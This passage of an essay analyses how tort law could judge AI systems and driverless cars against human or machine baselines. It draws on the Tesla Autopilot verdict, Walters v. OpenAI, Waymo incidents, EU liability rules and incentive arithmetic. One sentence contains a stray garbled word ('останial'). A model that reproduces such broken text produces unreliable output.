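Tesla objected that the three crashes differed from McGee's. Those drivers had their hands off the wheel, and none had pressed the accelerator, reached for something on the floor, or hit a vehicle standing sideways at the roadside. Bloom let the jury hear about all three crashes because the drivers had been distracted despite Tesla's monitoring system. Their distraction tended to show that Tesla knew the system did not keep people attentive. She excluded every other crash because the plaintiffs had not shown enough similarity.

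Bloom's approach closely resembles a failure-pattern test, since it grouped crashes by what went wrong and disregarded differences that had little to do with the failure. The grouping was fairly broad, because it included both a driver who was asleep and one who was watching a film. A maker might reasonably object that "distracted driver" also describes a great many crashes in cars without Autopilot.

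Her June order settled nearly forty disputes over evidence, but none was about whether Tesla could cite Autopilot's overall safety statistics. The jury heard from a statistician, Mendel Singer, in the first three days of the trial, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025). The verdict is therefore not a ruling that a good overall safety record is irrelevant, but it does show that a jury can hold a maker liable for a system's design even when the human driver was careless.

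In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The award against the company was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. Tesla asked for a new trial in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), partly because the jury had heard about "dissimilar accidents". Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

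On appeal, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief in July 2026 asking the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to ifeng's Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). With compensatory damages of $42.6 million, that cap would reduce the award by about $72 million. The attorneys general argue that very large punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society.

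A good safety record seems more relevant to punitive damages than to liability. Punitive damages depend mainly on how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, and Bloom noted in the June order that harm to other people can help show this. If a plaintiff may use other people's injuries to argue for a larger punishment, it would be fair to let the maker respond with evidence of injuries its system has prevented. Benavides's family would still receive full compensation from those responsible.

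### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025, a Georgia court considered whether releasing a system known to make errors is in itself careless. OpenAI's ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The accusation was false, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, arguing that it was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up.

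The court rejected this argument. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's explanation that Walters's rule would make a developer liable for any mistaken output, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Such a rule would impose strict liability. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher would have followed, and he had none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not try to rebut this.

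So a known error rate above zero does not prove negligence. The court examined the precautions OpenAI took rather than how often ChatGPT was wrong, so it did not hold that a low error rate disproves negligence. Under this reasoning, a developer whose model seldom erred could still lose if it had skipped a precaution that other careful developers take.

Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry's standard, and will therefore probably always meet it. In Choi's terms, meeting that standard would show ordinary care but not necessarily reasonable care.

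*Walters* is also a weak precedent. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court gave three independent reasons for rejecting the claim. The journalist could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, and he established within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters also conceded that he had no actual damages. A patient who followed a chatbot's wrong dosage would have a much stronger case on both points.

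### How error rates affect jurors

If courts admit a system's record, jurors must then decide how much weight to give it. Wells (1992), in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability*, found that people are reluctant to base a verdict on statistics alone. Participants read about a bus that had run over a dog. In one version, the Blue Bus Company ran 80 per cent of the buses on that road. In another, a witness who was right 80 per cent of the time identified the bus as blue. Participants thought the company about equally likely to be responsible in both versions, but far more of them held it liable when there was a witness.

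*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI's error rate can change verdicts. More than 1,300 American adults each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were randomly assigned to one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist had used no AI. In two, the radiologist had used AI, which either also missed the problem or found it. The останial two were the same as those with AI but also gave the AI's error rate.

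In the brain-bleed case, about 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the AI had found it. Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in both AI situations. Support for the patient fell from 50 to about 34 per cent when participants learned how rarely the AI missed a problem, presumably because a bleed that such reliable software had missed seemed hard to see. It fell from 73 to about 49 per cent when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Error rates had smaller effects in the lung-cancer case.

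The defendant in this study was a doctor, and the error rate was that of a tool the doctor used. Jurors judging the tool's maker might react differently, and might even think the error inexcusable because the system is nearly always right. Participants also decided without hearing lawyers challenge the figures or discussing the case with other jurors. Still, adding one sentence moved support by 16 to 24 percentage points, so judges have good reason to check that an error rate is relevant before a jury hears it.

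### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle, suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

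The difference matters because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. At 6 miles per hour, the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14. Although Waymo has one of the best safety records available, it did not rely on that record alone. It also compared its car with an attentive human in the same few seconds, which is an argument under the act test.

The comparison's weakness is that it takes the speed of 17 miles per hour as given and covers only who would have braked better from there. A careful person who saw a school, children and double-parked cars might already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for those surroundings.

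A rough calculation shows that Waymo's software would probably have avoided the child if it had approached at 15 miles per hour instead of 17, and that an attentive human would have done so by slowing to 9. With the same braking force over the same distance, the square of the starting speed minus the square of the impact speed stays constant. This difference is at least 17² − 6², or 253, for Waymo's car and 17² − 14², or 93, for the modelled human. A car stops in time if the square of its starting speed is below the relevant difference, as 15² (225) and 9² (81) are.

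Jurors can judge from experience whether 9 miles per hour, or even 15, is a reasonable speed outside a school at drop-off. If the child's family sued, the court should let their expert run Waymo's model with other approach speeds and reaction times, since Waymo built the model and holds the recordings.

### Regulators and failure patterns

Regulators have acted against specific errors by Waymo's cars without disputing the company's overall record. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software. Its chief safety officer said the company was proud of having far fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers, but that its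 cars should do better around school buses.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that month that the cars were still carrying passengers on city streets. Most of the evidence for Waymo's low crash rate comes from those streets.

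Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it reported no injuries from the school-bus violations. A test based on injury rates would therefore have missed both problems, and no one could have sued for negligence, which requires an injury. Regulators can act before someone gets hurt, and they can limit the remedy to the situation in which the system fails. Waymo's record on city streets was a reason to let it continue there, but it was poor evidence of how it would handle closed freeways.

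A later victim could use some of what regulators learn. In the Tesla case, Bloom ruled that the jury could not see the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, although its investigators' factual reports were admissible. She admitted a 2023 recall of Autopilot only to show that a change had been feasible. The earlier incidents are more useful to a plaintiff. If a Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus and hit a child, the earlier violations in Austin would probably satisfy her similarity test, since the situation and perhaps the software would be the same. They would show that Waymo knew of the danger, and its average record would not rebut that.

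### Inferring fault from the accident

The first victim of a new kind of error has no earlier incidents to cite, so they must prove fault in some other way. Casey's solution is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian, who could not say why it fell. The court let him rely on the accident itself as evidence of negligence, because barrels do not ordinarily fall out of warehouses when people handle them with care.

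The version for products applies when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. Casey would treat the software like the inside of the warehouse. Investigators would reconstruct the crash from the car's recordings and look first for carelessness by the people involved. If they found none, they would infer that the car was at fault, and the maker could then offer evidence against that.

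Casey reports that roughly this has already happened in California. Of at least 120 crashes involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and September 2018, 86 happened in autonomous mode. Investigators assigned fault in all of them without reading the software, and blamed the automated system in only two.

That success depends on good recordings and on who interprets them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Arizona. Uber released poor-quality dashcam video, from which the local police chief concluded that she "came from the shadows." Casey uses the case as a warning against judging a robot by what a human could have seen. The crash also shows why an injured person needs access to all the sensor data, not only the part a company chooses to publish.

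Courts also limit the inference. In most states, it allows but does not require a jury to find negligence. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike had tipped over and injured his passenger. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that the trial judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist proved otherwise. Vehicles can tip over for many reasons, and an accident supports the inference only if carelessness or a defect is the usual explanation.

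Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, described earlier, would extend similar reasoning to general-purpose AI by letting a plaintiff reach the jury with the model's behaviour as the only evidence. He would also broaden the duty of care so that victims could sometimes recover for economic or emotional injury, not only physical harm.

A victim whose claim reaches a jury could still lose. The developer could present evidence of its testing and precautions, and a judge might also admit its error rate. But under the doctrine, a good record could not end the case early, which matters because a victim often cannot discover what a developer did wrong without a lawsuit. The doctrine's vaguest part is whether a model fell short of people's "legitimate expectations" of safety. A developer might try to lower those expectations with disclaimers, as OpenAI's warnings helped it do in Walters, and courts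 would have to decide when a warning is enough.

The EU's new product liability directive makes it easier for injured people to prove that a product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

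A fleet average would rarely be enough to do so, because it does not explain why one car steered into a cyclist in plain view. The directive also lets courts consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, so a European victim could make fuller use of one than the plaintiffs in Florida could. Makers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

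In Europe, by contrast, a bad record can decide a claim. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a batch of pacemakers or implantable defibrillators had an abnormal risk of failure, a court could treat every device in it as defective, without proof that the particular patient's device had the fault. But a low failure rate does not prove that every device in a batch is sound, so a patient whose device fails can still recover damages.

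### Paying people who lose under a rate test

A legislature might adopt a rate test anyway, to make liability predictable or to encourage safer cars. It would then have to decide what happens to the 100 people injured each year by the fleet in the running example. One option is a no-fault fund, which pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless.

Vaccines are the closest American precedent. They prevent far more harm than they cause, but they seriously injure a few people. Since the late 1980s, a federal programme has compensated those people from a tax on each dose. They do not have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong, and a vaccine's excellent overall record is no reason to deny their claims.

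The fleet's victims lose $20 million a year, so a fund that paid them in full would need 20 cents a mile, plus administrative costs. If medical bills and lost earnings made up half the losses, and the fund covered those but not pain and suffering, it would need 10 cents. Human drivers would have caused 80 cents of harm a mile. Full compensation would therefore use only a third of the $60 million a year that society saves from reduced injuries.

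How much each maker pays into the fund affects safety. If every maker pays the same amount per mile, a maker that fixes the turning error saves almost nothing. If each pays according to the injuries its own cars cause, it has the same reason to fix the error as under strict liability, probably with lower legal costs. Abraham and Rabin (2019) proposed a similar scheme in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. Manufacturers would pay for all bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, and victims would give up the right to sue them. The scheme would begin once a quarter of the vehicles on the road were highly automated.

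Britain uses insurance instead. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to argue about software, because the insurer and the manufacturer do that. A country could combine this with a rate test by applying the test only to the insurer's claim against the manufacturer. The cyclist would receive her money either way, and the fleet's record would affect only which company ultimately paid.

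Neither arrangement fully answers the corrective-justice objection. A payment from a fund covers the cyclist's losses without anyone deciding that she was wronged. A legislature could let her choose between the fund and a negligence claim, but the people with the strongest claims would tend to sue. The maker would then pay for both the fund and many of the 30 lawsuits that the rate test was supposed to prevent.

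## Updating the baseline as machines improve

In the running example, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with a rate of 2 is twice as safe. If most traffic in twenty years consists of driverless cars with a rate of 1, the same fleet will be one of the more dangerous on the road. If a legislature fixed the baseline permanently at 4, the fleet would still pass. To keep the baseline current, the legislature could instead write a formula that responds to new crash data, order officials to revise the figure every few years, or let courts decide when an industry has fallen behind.

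### The mixed baseline over time

Diamantis's mixed baseline moves by formula. If s is the AI share of all miles driven,

mixed baseline = (1 − s) × human rate + s × AI rate

If human drivers have an accident rate of 4 and AI drivers have a rate of 1, the average rate is 4 − 3s, where s is the AI share of driving. Suppose a small company also runs a few cars with a rate of 2, too few to affect the average.

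| AI share of miles | Mixed baseline | Small company with a rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.97 | Passes |
| 50% | 2.5 | Passes |
| 90% | 1.3 | Fails |

The small company passes until the AI share reaches two thirds. After that it is liable for every crash its cars cause, even though they drive exactly as before. Diamantis sees it as an advantage that the standard becomes stricter for AI as algorithms improve and spread.

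The table assumes that the human rate stays at 4, but that depends on who gives up driving. In the earlier example, impaired people drive 20 million of 100 million miles and have 10 crashes per million, while everyone else has 2.5. Suppose a fleet with a rate of 1 takes over 20 million miles. The mixed baseline falls to 2.2 if the fleet replaces all the impaired drivers, but only to 3.7 if it replaces only sober, attentive ones. A rival with a rate of 3 would fail in the first case and pass in the second, although the AI share is 20 per cent in both.

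The mixed baseline can also rise. If human drivers had an accident rate of 4 and a cheap system with a rate of 6 took over half of all driving, the baseline would be 5. Another system with a rate of 4.5 would then pass despite being worse than the people it replaced. A legislature could prevent this by capping the baseline at the human rate.

A different problem appears when people have almost stopped driving. The baseline is then close to the AI systems' average crash rate, and unless they are all equally safe, at least one must crash more often than average. In the discussion of rival systems, fleets A and B had 1 and 1.1 crashes per million miles. If they share the AI driving equally, B passes as long as people do more than about 1.7 per cent of all driving. Below that, B owes $22 million for its 110 crashes, as it would under the best-rival test.

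### Leaving out the defendant's own miles

It seems unfair to include a company's own crashes in the average that judges it, because a large company would pull the average towards its own rate. In fact this never changes whether the company passes. Let d be the defendant's rate, w its share of all miles, and r the combined rate of everyone else. Then

mixed baseline = w × d + (1 − w) × r

Subtracting this from the defendant's rate gives

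d − mixed baseline = (1 − w) × (d − r)

Unless the defendant does all the driving, 1 − w is positive, so the defendant's rate is above the mixed baseline exactly when it is above everyone else's rate.

A company's own improvements raise the standard for its rivals but not for itself. If it is the only AI supplier, everyone else is human, so it is still tested against the human baseline, and the fall from 3.97 to 1.3 in the table makes no difference. Suppose such a company does 900 million of a billion miles a year, and a series of bad updates raises its rate from 1 to 3.9 injury crashes per million miles. It would cause 2,610 more injury crashes a year and still pass, because its rate would be below the human rate of 3.97.

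Including the company's own miles in the baseline makes its crash rate appear closer to that baseline. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and the company has 5. If the company does 90 per cent of the driving, the mixed baseline is 4.9, so the company exceeds it by only 0.1 instead of 1. A legislature that charged for excess harm would then collect a tenth of what it should, so it ought to leave the defendant's miles out. If one company did all the driving, its rate would equal the baseline by definition and it could never fail the test. The law would need to keep an old human figure for that case.

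### When a whole industry is behind

A court can raise a standard even if no rival has improved. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning of stronger winds the evening before the gale, and four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of an earlier forecast. Neither tug received the warning because the only radios on board, the masters' own sets, were not working.

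Only one coastal line had equipped its tugs with radios, so the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could argue that it had done what nearly everyone did. Hand (1932) rejected that defence because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A radio cost little, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of distant weather. Some owners had thought radios necessary, and Hand concluded that "they were right, and the others too slack". He added that some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if nobody else does.

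This reasoning would fit the case of the 15 pedestrians whom the running example's fleet hits in the dark. If one company had installed the $1 million fix, a court could hold that the others should have done so too. But Hand compared equipment, and he did not require every tug line to lose as few barges as the best one. His approach therefore raises the standard for one failure pattern at a time, and only after somebody has been hurt and sued. Courts that use it may also judge with hindsight. In 1932 Hand wrote that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", but he was deciding what a careful owner would have done in 1928.

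The exception that lets doctors rely on their profession's customs has weakened, as Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau describe in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held that an ophthalmologist should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although ophthalmologists did not routinely test people that young. No other court followed the decision directly, but by 2009 almost half the states had replaced custom with a standard of reasonable care.

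New technology can quickly become compulsory. In 1910 a court in Washington heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and declined to treat the lack of an X-ray as negligence in itself. By 1928 a court in Oregon accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to establish a case of negligence.

Courts find it harder to lower a standard than to raise it. Early studies suggested that electronically monitoring a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Later studies undermined those predictions, but Froomkin and colleagues report that juries kept finding against doctors. A doctor who stops using a disappointing device risks being the only one in the hospital without it when something goes wrong. The same could happen with an AI system that a court endorsed because of early studies.

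### Switching from a human benchmark to a machine one

The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a simpler update in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). It recommended extending vicarious liability to organisations that use an autonomous system in place of a human helper, which requires a way to decide whether the system misbehaved. The group would judge the system by the human standard at first, then compare it with similar technology on the market once such systems prevent harm better than people do.

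Their example is a hospital with a surgical robot. If the robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, it is easy to say that the robot performed badly. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the court should ask whether the hospital ought to have bought a better robot. Experts would answer that question the same way they would for an X-ray machine. The court would therefore compare the robot with what the hospital could reasonably have been expected to use, which excludes a superior robot that its inventor refuses to sell.

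The experts said they had discussed the benchmark in some depth without reaching a final conclusion, but found judging a system against comparable ones the most convincing answer. That benchmark leaves a gap when every system shares a weakness. Suppose every driverless car on the market misreads temporary lanes at roadworks, although the cars are much safer than people overall. A worker hit at a roadworks site could not show that a comparable system would have done better, even though any attentive person would have avoided the crash. Smith predicts that a plaintiff will win if either a person or a comparable system would have avoided the harm, which would close this gap. A legislature that likes the expert group's idea could add the machine benchmark and keep the human one as a minimum.

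If the benchmark switches from human to machine performance when machines overtake people, the two standards are about equal and nobody faces a sudden jump. The standard jumps if a court recognises the change years late, when machines may already be four times as safe as people.

### Judging people against machines

Abbott would go further and apply the machine standard to human defendants. Suppose a woman is driving at 40 miles per hour when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead, and she cannot stop in time. Today she might not be liable if no reasonable driver could have stopped. Under Abbott's rule, the child's lawyer could show that the same model of car stops in about 100 feet under automated control, and the driver would be liable even though she did her best.

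In reply to the obvious complaint that this is unfair, he argues that negligence law already treats some people this way. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the court refused to judge a man of low intelligence by a lower standard than everyone else. In 1919, a Minnesota court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy. On this view, an average driver in a world of better machines is in the same position as a below-average driver now, and it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a computer was driving.

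Abbott would require the plaintiff to prove that a computer could have done the task and that using one was practicable. The human standard would still apply if:

- no suitable system existed at the time
- the defendant could not get one
- it was prohibitively expensive
- there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation requiring one.

Abbott also considers a milder version, in which the law would keep the reasonable person but assume that such a person uses a self-driving car. He rejects it because of cases like this one. A self-driving car is ten times as safe as a person in general but only half as safe on ice, and a woman driving herself skids on black ice and causes a crash that a careful driver could not have avoided. She would be liable under the milder version for having driven at all, but probably not under Abbott's rule, because the computer would have skidded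 too.

Abbott expects his rule to make people almost strictly liable, but in the running example the change seems small at first. Human drivers have 400 crashes and are already liable for the 300 that carelessness causes. On the simplest reading, the fleet would have avoided 330 of the 400, so holding people to its standard would make them liable for only 30 more and raise their bill from 60 to 66 cents a mile. The increase is small because most human crashes already involve behaviour that a jury would call careless. People's liability becomes almost strict only when machines can avoid nearly every crash.

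The rule still changes what a finding of negligence means, because the 30 additional drivers did nothing anyone would blame them for. An economist may accept that, since the higher bill encourages people to switch to safer cars. On the corrective-justice view, it is hard to say what those drivers did wrong, other than choose to drive.

### Doctors and the pressure to defer

In medicine, the doctor judged against the machine may also be the one who is supposed to check it. Froomkin and colleagues argue that once software is demonstrably better than doctors at a type of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. A doctor who then overrules it takes a great legal risk, because the patient's lawyer can point to the software's better record. It is much harder to sue a doctor who makes an error by following the software. They note a parallel in aviation, where a court may infer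 negligence from a pilot's decision to switch off the autopilot in a crisis.

The advice to defer to the software is sensible for each doctor but leads to more errors overall. Suppose that out of 1,000 scans, the software misjudges 20 and the doctor 60, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on about 78 scans, and the software is right on about 59 of those, so a doctor who has to choose should trust the software. But the doctor is right on the other 19, which are nearly all of the software's mistakes. If a second doctor, as good as the first, settled each disagreement, only about 6 errors would remain instead of 20. Real errors overlap more than this, because a difficult scan is difficult for everyone. If the first doctor doesn't report disagreements for fear of a lawsuit, those 78 scans won't get a second review.

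Froomkin and colleagues worry more about the later effects. Hospitals would need fewer specialists and train fewer, so fewer people could recognise a mistake. New medical records would mostly contain the software's decisions and their results. If the software consistently chose a mediocre treatment, the records would contain few patients who had received a better one, leaving little evidence for improving later versions or for an outside audit. The danger is greater for treatment than for diagnosis, since patients with the same symptoms would all receive the same care.

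Some of the conditions for this argument now seem to hold. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, treatment recommendations and managing several chronic diseases among the tasks at which AI reportedly outperforms physicians. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes doctors as exposed to liability both for relying on a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool. In the mock-juror study of radiologists described earlier, participants sided with the patient most often when the AI had found a brain bleed that the doctor missed, which supports the concern about overruling software.

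Others worry less about the loss of skill. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that doctors have always lost skills that new technology made redundant, and that the loss matters mainly if the technology fails, so it will matter less as AI becomes more reliable. This argument is persuasive for failures that everyone notices, such as a power cut, but it does not address the case Froomkin and colleagues have in mind, where software keeps running and makes errors that nobody notices.

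They consider several changes to the law, including a safe harbour for doctors who overrule the software, unless the decision was grossly negligent. This would protect the doctors who made the 19 correct objections, but also those who made the 59 wrong ones. They prefer to define the standard of care as the software plus meaningful review by a doctor, who would still have to justify overruling it on the facts. They admit that hospitals would have to pay for both, which would be expensive and might leave some patients unable to afford care. Meaningful review also depends on what the reviewer can do, and an article in the Harvard JOLT Digest objects that laws requiring human oversight presume that people can effectively monitor systems with superhuman abilities. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would base legal responsibility on whether the institution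 has validated the system and can explain it, rather than on statistical performance alone, partly because a good average can hide harm to minority groups.

A moving baseline in medicine therefore needs a human check that doctors can carry out without being judged negligent for it. A hospital could have doctors record their own reading of at least a sample of scans before they see the software's. That would preserve some skill and some independent data without making any patient's care worse.

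### Rules tied to the best performers

Legislatures already use moving standards outside tort law. The US Clean Air Act ties some emission limits to the cleanest plants in operation. For waste incinerators, the limit for a new unit must be at least as strict as what the best-controlled similar unit achieves in practice. The limit for existing units can be looser, but no looser than the average of the best-performing 12 per cent. The Act sets a similar minimum level of strictness for hazardous air pollutants from other industrial sources.

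Suppose regulators applied this to 25 driverless fleets, and the safest three had 0.8, 1 and 1.2 crashes per million miles. New fleets would have to achieve 0.8 and existing ones 1. The method works less well with only a handful of companies. For hazardous pollutants, the Act uses the best five sources when a category has fewer than 30, which would include every company in an industry of five robotaxi companies.

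Japan's Top Runner programme, begun in 1998, applies the idea to the energy efficiency of cars and appliances. Officials set each target by taking the most efficient model on the market and adding the technical progress they expect over the next few years, according to training material from the Energy Conservation Center, Japan (ECCJ, 2019). Manufacturers then have 3 to 10 years to reach the target, depending on the product, according to the business alliance JASE-W's *Japanese Energy Efficient Technologies*. A product that misses the target can stay on sale, which the IEA's *Top Runner Programme* describes as a difference from other countries' rules.

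The table compares the improvements that officials forecast with those that manufacturers achieved. The figures for periods ending in 2003 or 2004 come from ECCJ's *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), and the later ones from a presentation published by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

| Product | Period | Forecast improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
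| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

According to bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency, manufacturers improved efficiency by 48 per cent across 13 product groups, where officials had expected 35 per cent. These results are encouraging but do not show how much the programme achieved, because nobody knows how far efficiency would have risen without it. The refrigerator makers beat their forecasts by a wide margin twice, which may also mean that the forecasts were too modest.

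Even the missed target was less of a failure than it looks. Officials had set the 2010 target for small air conditioners only 3 to 4 per cent above the best models of 2005, according to IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC, Split AC*. They expected the average to rise by 22.4 per cent, so the best model of 2005 must already have been about 18 per cent better than the average. The actual rise of 16.3 per cent therefore brought the average product of 2010 almost level with the best of 2005.

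Safety is harder to rank than efficiency. A laboratory can measure an air conditioner's electricity use in a short test, whereas the fleet with the fewest crashes may only have been lucky. If ten equally safe fleets each average 10 crashes a year, there is an even chance that at least one will have 5 or fewer in a given year. A regulator who tied the standard to the best record would demand a rate that no fleet, including the apparent leader, could reliably achieve. The regulator could instead use one year's crashes to pick the leader and that fleet's crashes the next year to set the standard, since luck in the first year does not carry over. Averaging the records of several of the best fleets also helps, but less, because all of them were probably somewhat lucky.

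### Intervals, tolerance and older systems

The Clean Air Act requires the government to review its standards for new sources of pollution at least every eight years, unless it considers a review unnecessary. In 1990, Congress doubled the interval from four years, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. When officials revise a limit, the Act requires them to consider any larger reductions that plants have already "achieved in practice".

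Eight years between reviews would be too long for driverless cars. If their crash rate fell by 20 per cent a year from 1 crash per million miles, a baseline set at the starting rate would be about six times the actual rate after eight years. But frequent updates pick up chance variation. A fleet that has 10 crashes in 10 million miles could plausibly have a true rate from 0.5 to 1.8 crashes per million miles. For an industry with 1,000 crashes a year, the measured rate would be accurate to within about 6 per cent. A baseline for injury crashes could reasonably be updated every year from the whole industry's figures, and one for deaths only every few years.

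Chance variation does more harm under a rule that the baseline may fall but never rise. A fleet whose true rate stays at 10 crashes a year for ten years has an even chance of recording 5 or fewer in its best year, and the rule would then hold it to that number permanently. Setting the baseline from an average over several years avoids most of this problem.

Companies also need to know the baseline in advance. If officials calculate the 2030 baseline from crashes in 2030, a company cannot find out whether it is passing until the year is over. Officials could instead publish it in late 2029, using the latest complete data. A court should use the baseline in force on the day of the crash. Otherwise, the small company with a rate of 2 could be passing when it has a crash, with the AI share at 50 per cent, but lose at trial because the share has since reached 90 per cent.

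A tolerance gives companies more time to catch up. If the law let a fleet exceed the mixed baseline by 25 per cent, the small company would pass until the AI share reached 80 per cent instead of 67. If the share grew by 10 percentage points a year, that would give the company another 16 months, but people injured by its cars during that time would recover nothing from it under a rate test.

Updating the baseline is hardest for systems already in use. The Clean Air Act is more lenient towards existing incinerators than new ones because rebuilding an incinerator is expensive. Top Runner targets apply to the products that manufacturers ship, so a family can keep its old refrigerator. There is less reason for leniency with software, since a maker can often update every car overnight. There is more reason for it when a car was built without a sensor that works in the dark, because adding hardware,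 like rebuilding an incinerator, is expensive.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would make producers strictly liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as they still control the updates. This includes failing to supply an update needed to maintain the expected level of safety while the producer is required to provide updates. The producer would have to keep a car as safe as people were entitled to expect, but not make it as safe as the newest model. The EU's product liability directive similarly does not require older products to match better ones that arrive later. Under either rule, a company would have to repair a fault that hackers had discovered in a five-year-old car, but would not have to fit the car with this year's sensors.

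Forcing old systems off the road can also cause more crashes than it prevents. Suppose an old fleet has 2 crashes per million miles, a new fleet has 1 and human drivers have 4. Over 100 million miles, the old fleet causes 200 crashes. If the law removes it and all its passengers move to the new fleet, there will be 100. But if more than a third of the miles go back to human drivers instead, there will be more than 200. Charging the company $200,000 for each of the old fleet's 100 extra crashes would avoid an abrupt withdrawal. The charge would come to 20 cents a mile, and the company could keep the cars running until replacing them was cheaper than paying it.

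## Predicting how developers will respond to each standard

A maker decides when to release a system, how much to spend on its safety, how much and in what conditions it operates, and what to tell outsiders about its failures. A legal standard changes the cost of each decision. Two rules can therefore impose the same liability costs on a maker today but lead to very different fleets in five years.

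### What the next avoided crash is worth

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, each crash costs the injured person $100,000, and the legislature sets a threshold of 400 crashes, the number human drivers would have had. The table shows what the maker owes.

| Crashes a year | Strict liability | Fixed threshold | Excess-harm liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | $41 million | $41 million | $1 million |
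| 390 | $39 million | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

With 410 crashes, the maker would spend up to $41 million to get down to 400 under the fixed threshold, although avoiding those 10 crashes saves victims only $1 million. Under excess-harm liability, it would spend no more than that $1 million. Once the fleet is at 390, neither rule gives the maker any reason to reduce crashes further. Cutting them from 390 to 100 would save victims $29 million, but it would lower the maker's liability only under strict liability, also by $29 million.

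Under the fixed threshold, a maker with 900 crashes and no affordable way of reaching 400 still saves $100,000 for each crash it avoids, exactly as under strict liability. But makers just above the threshold have too strong an incentive to reduce crashes, and those below it have none.

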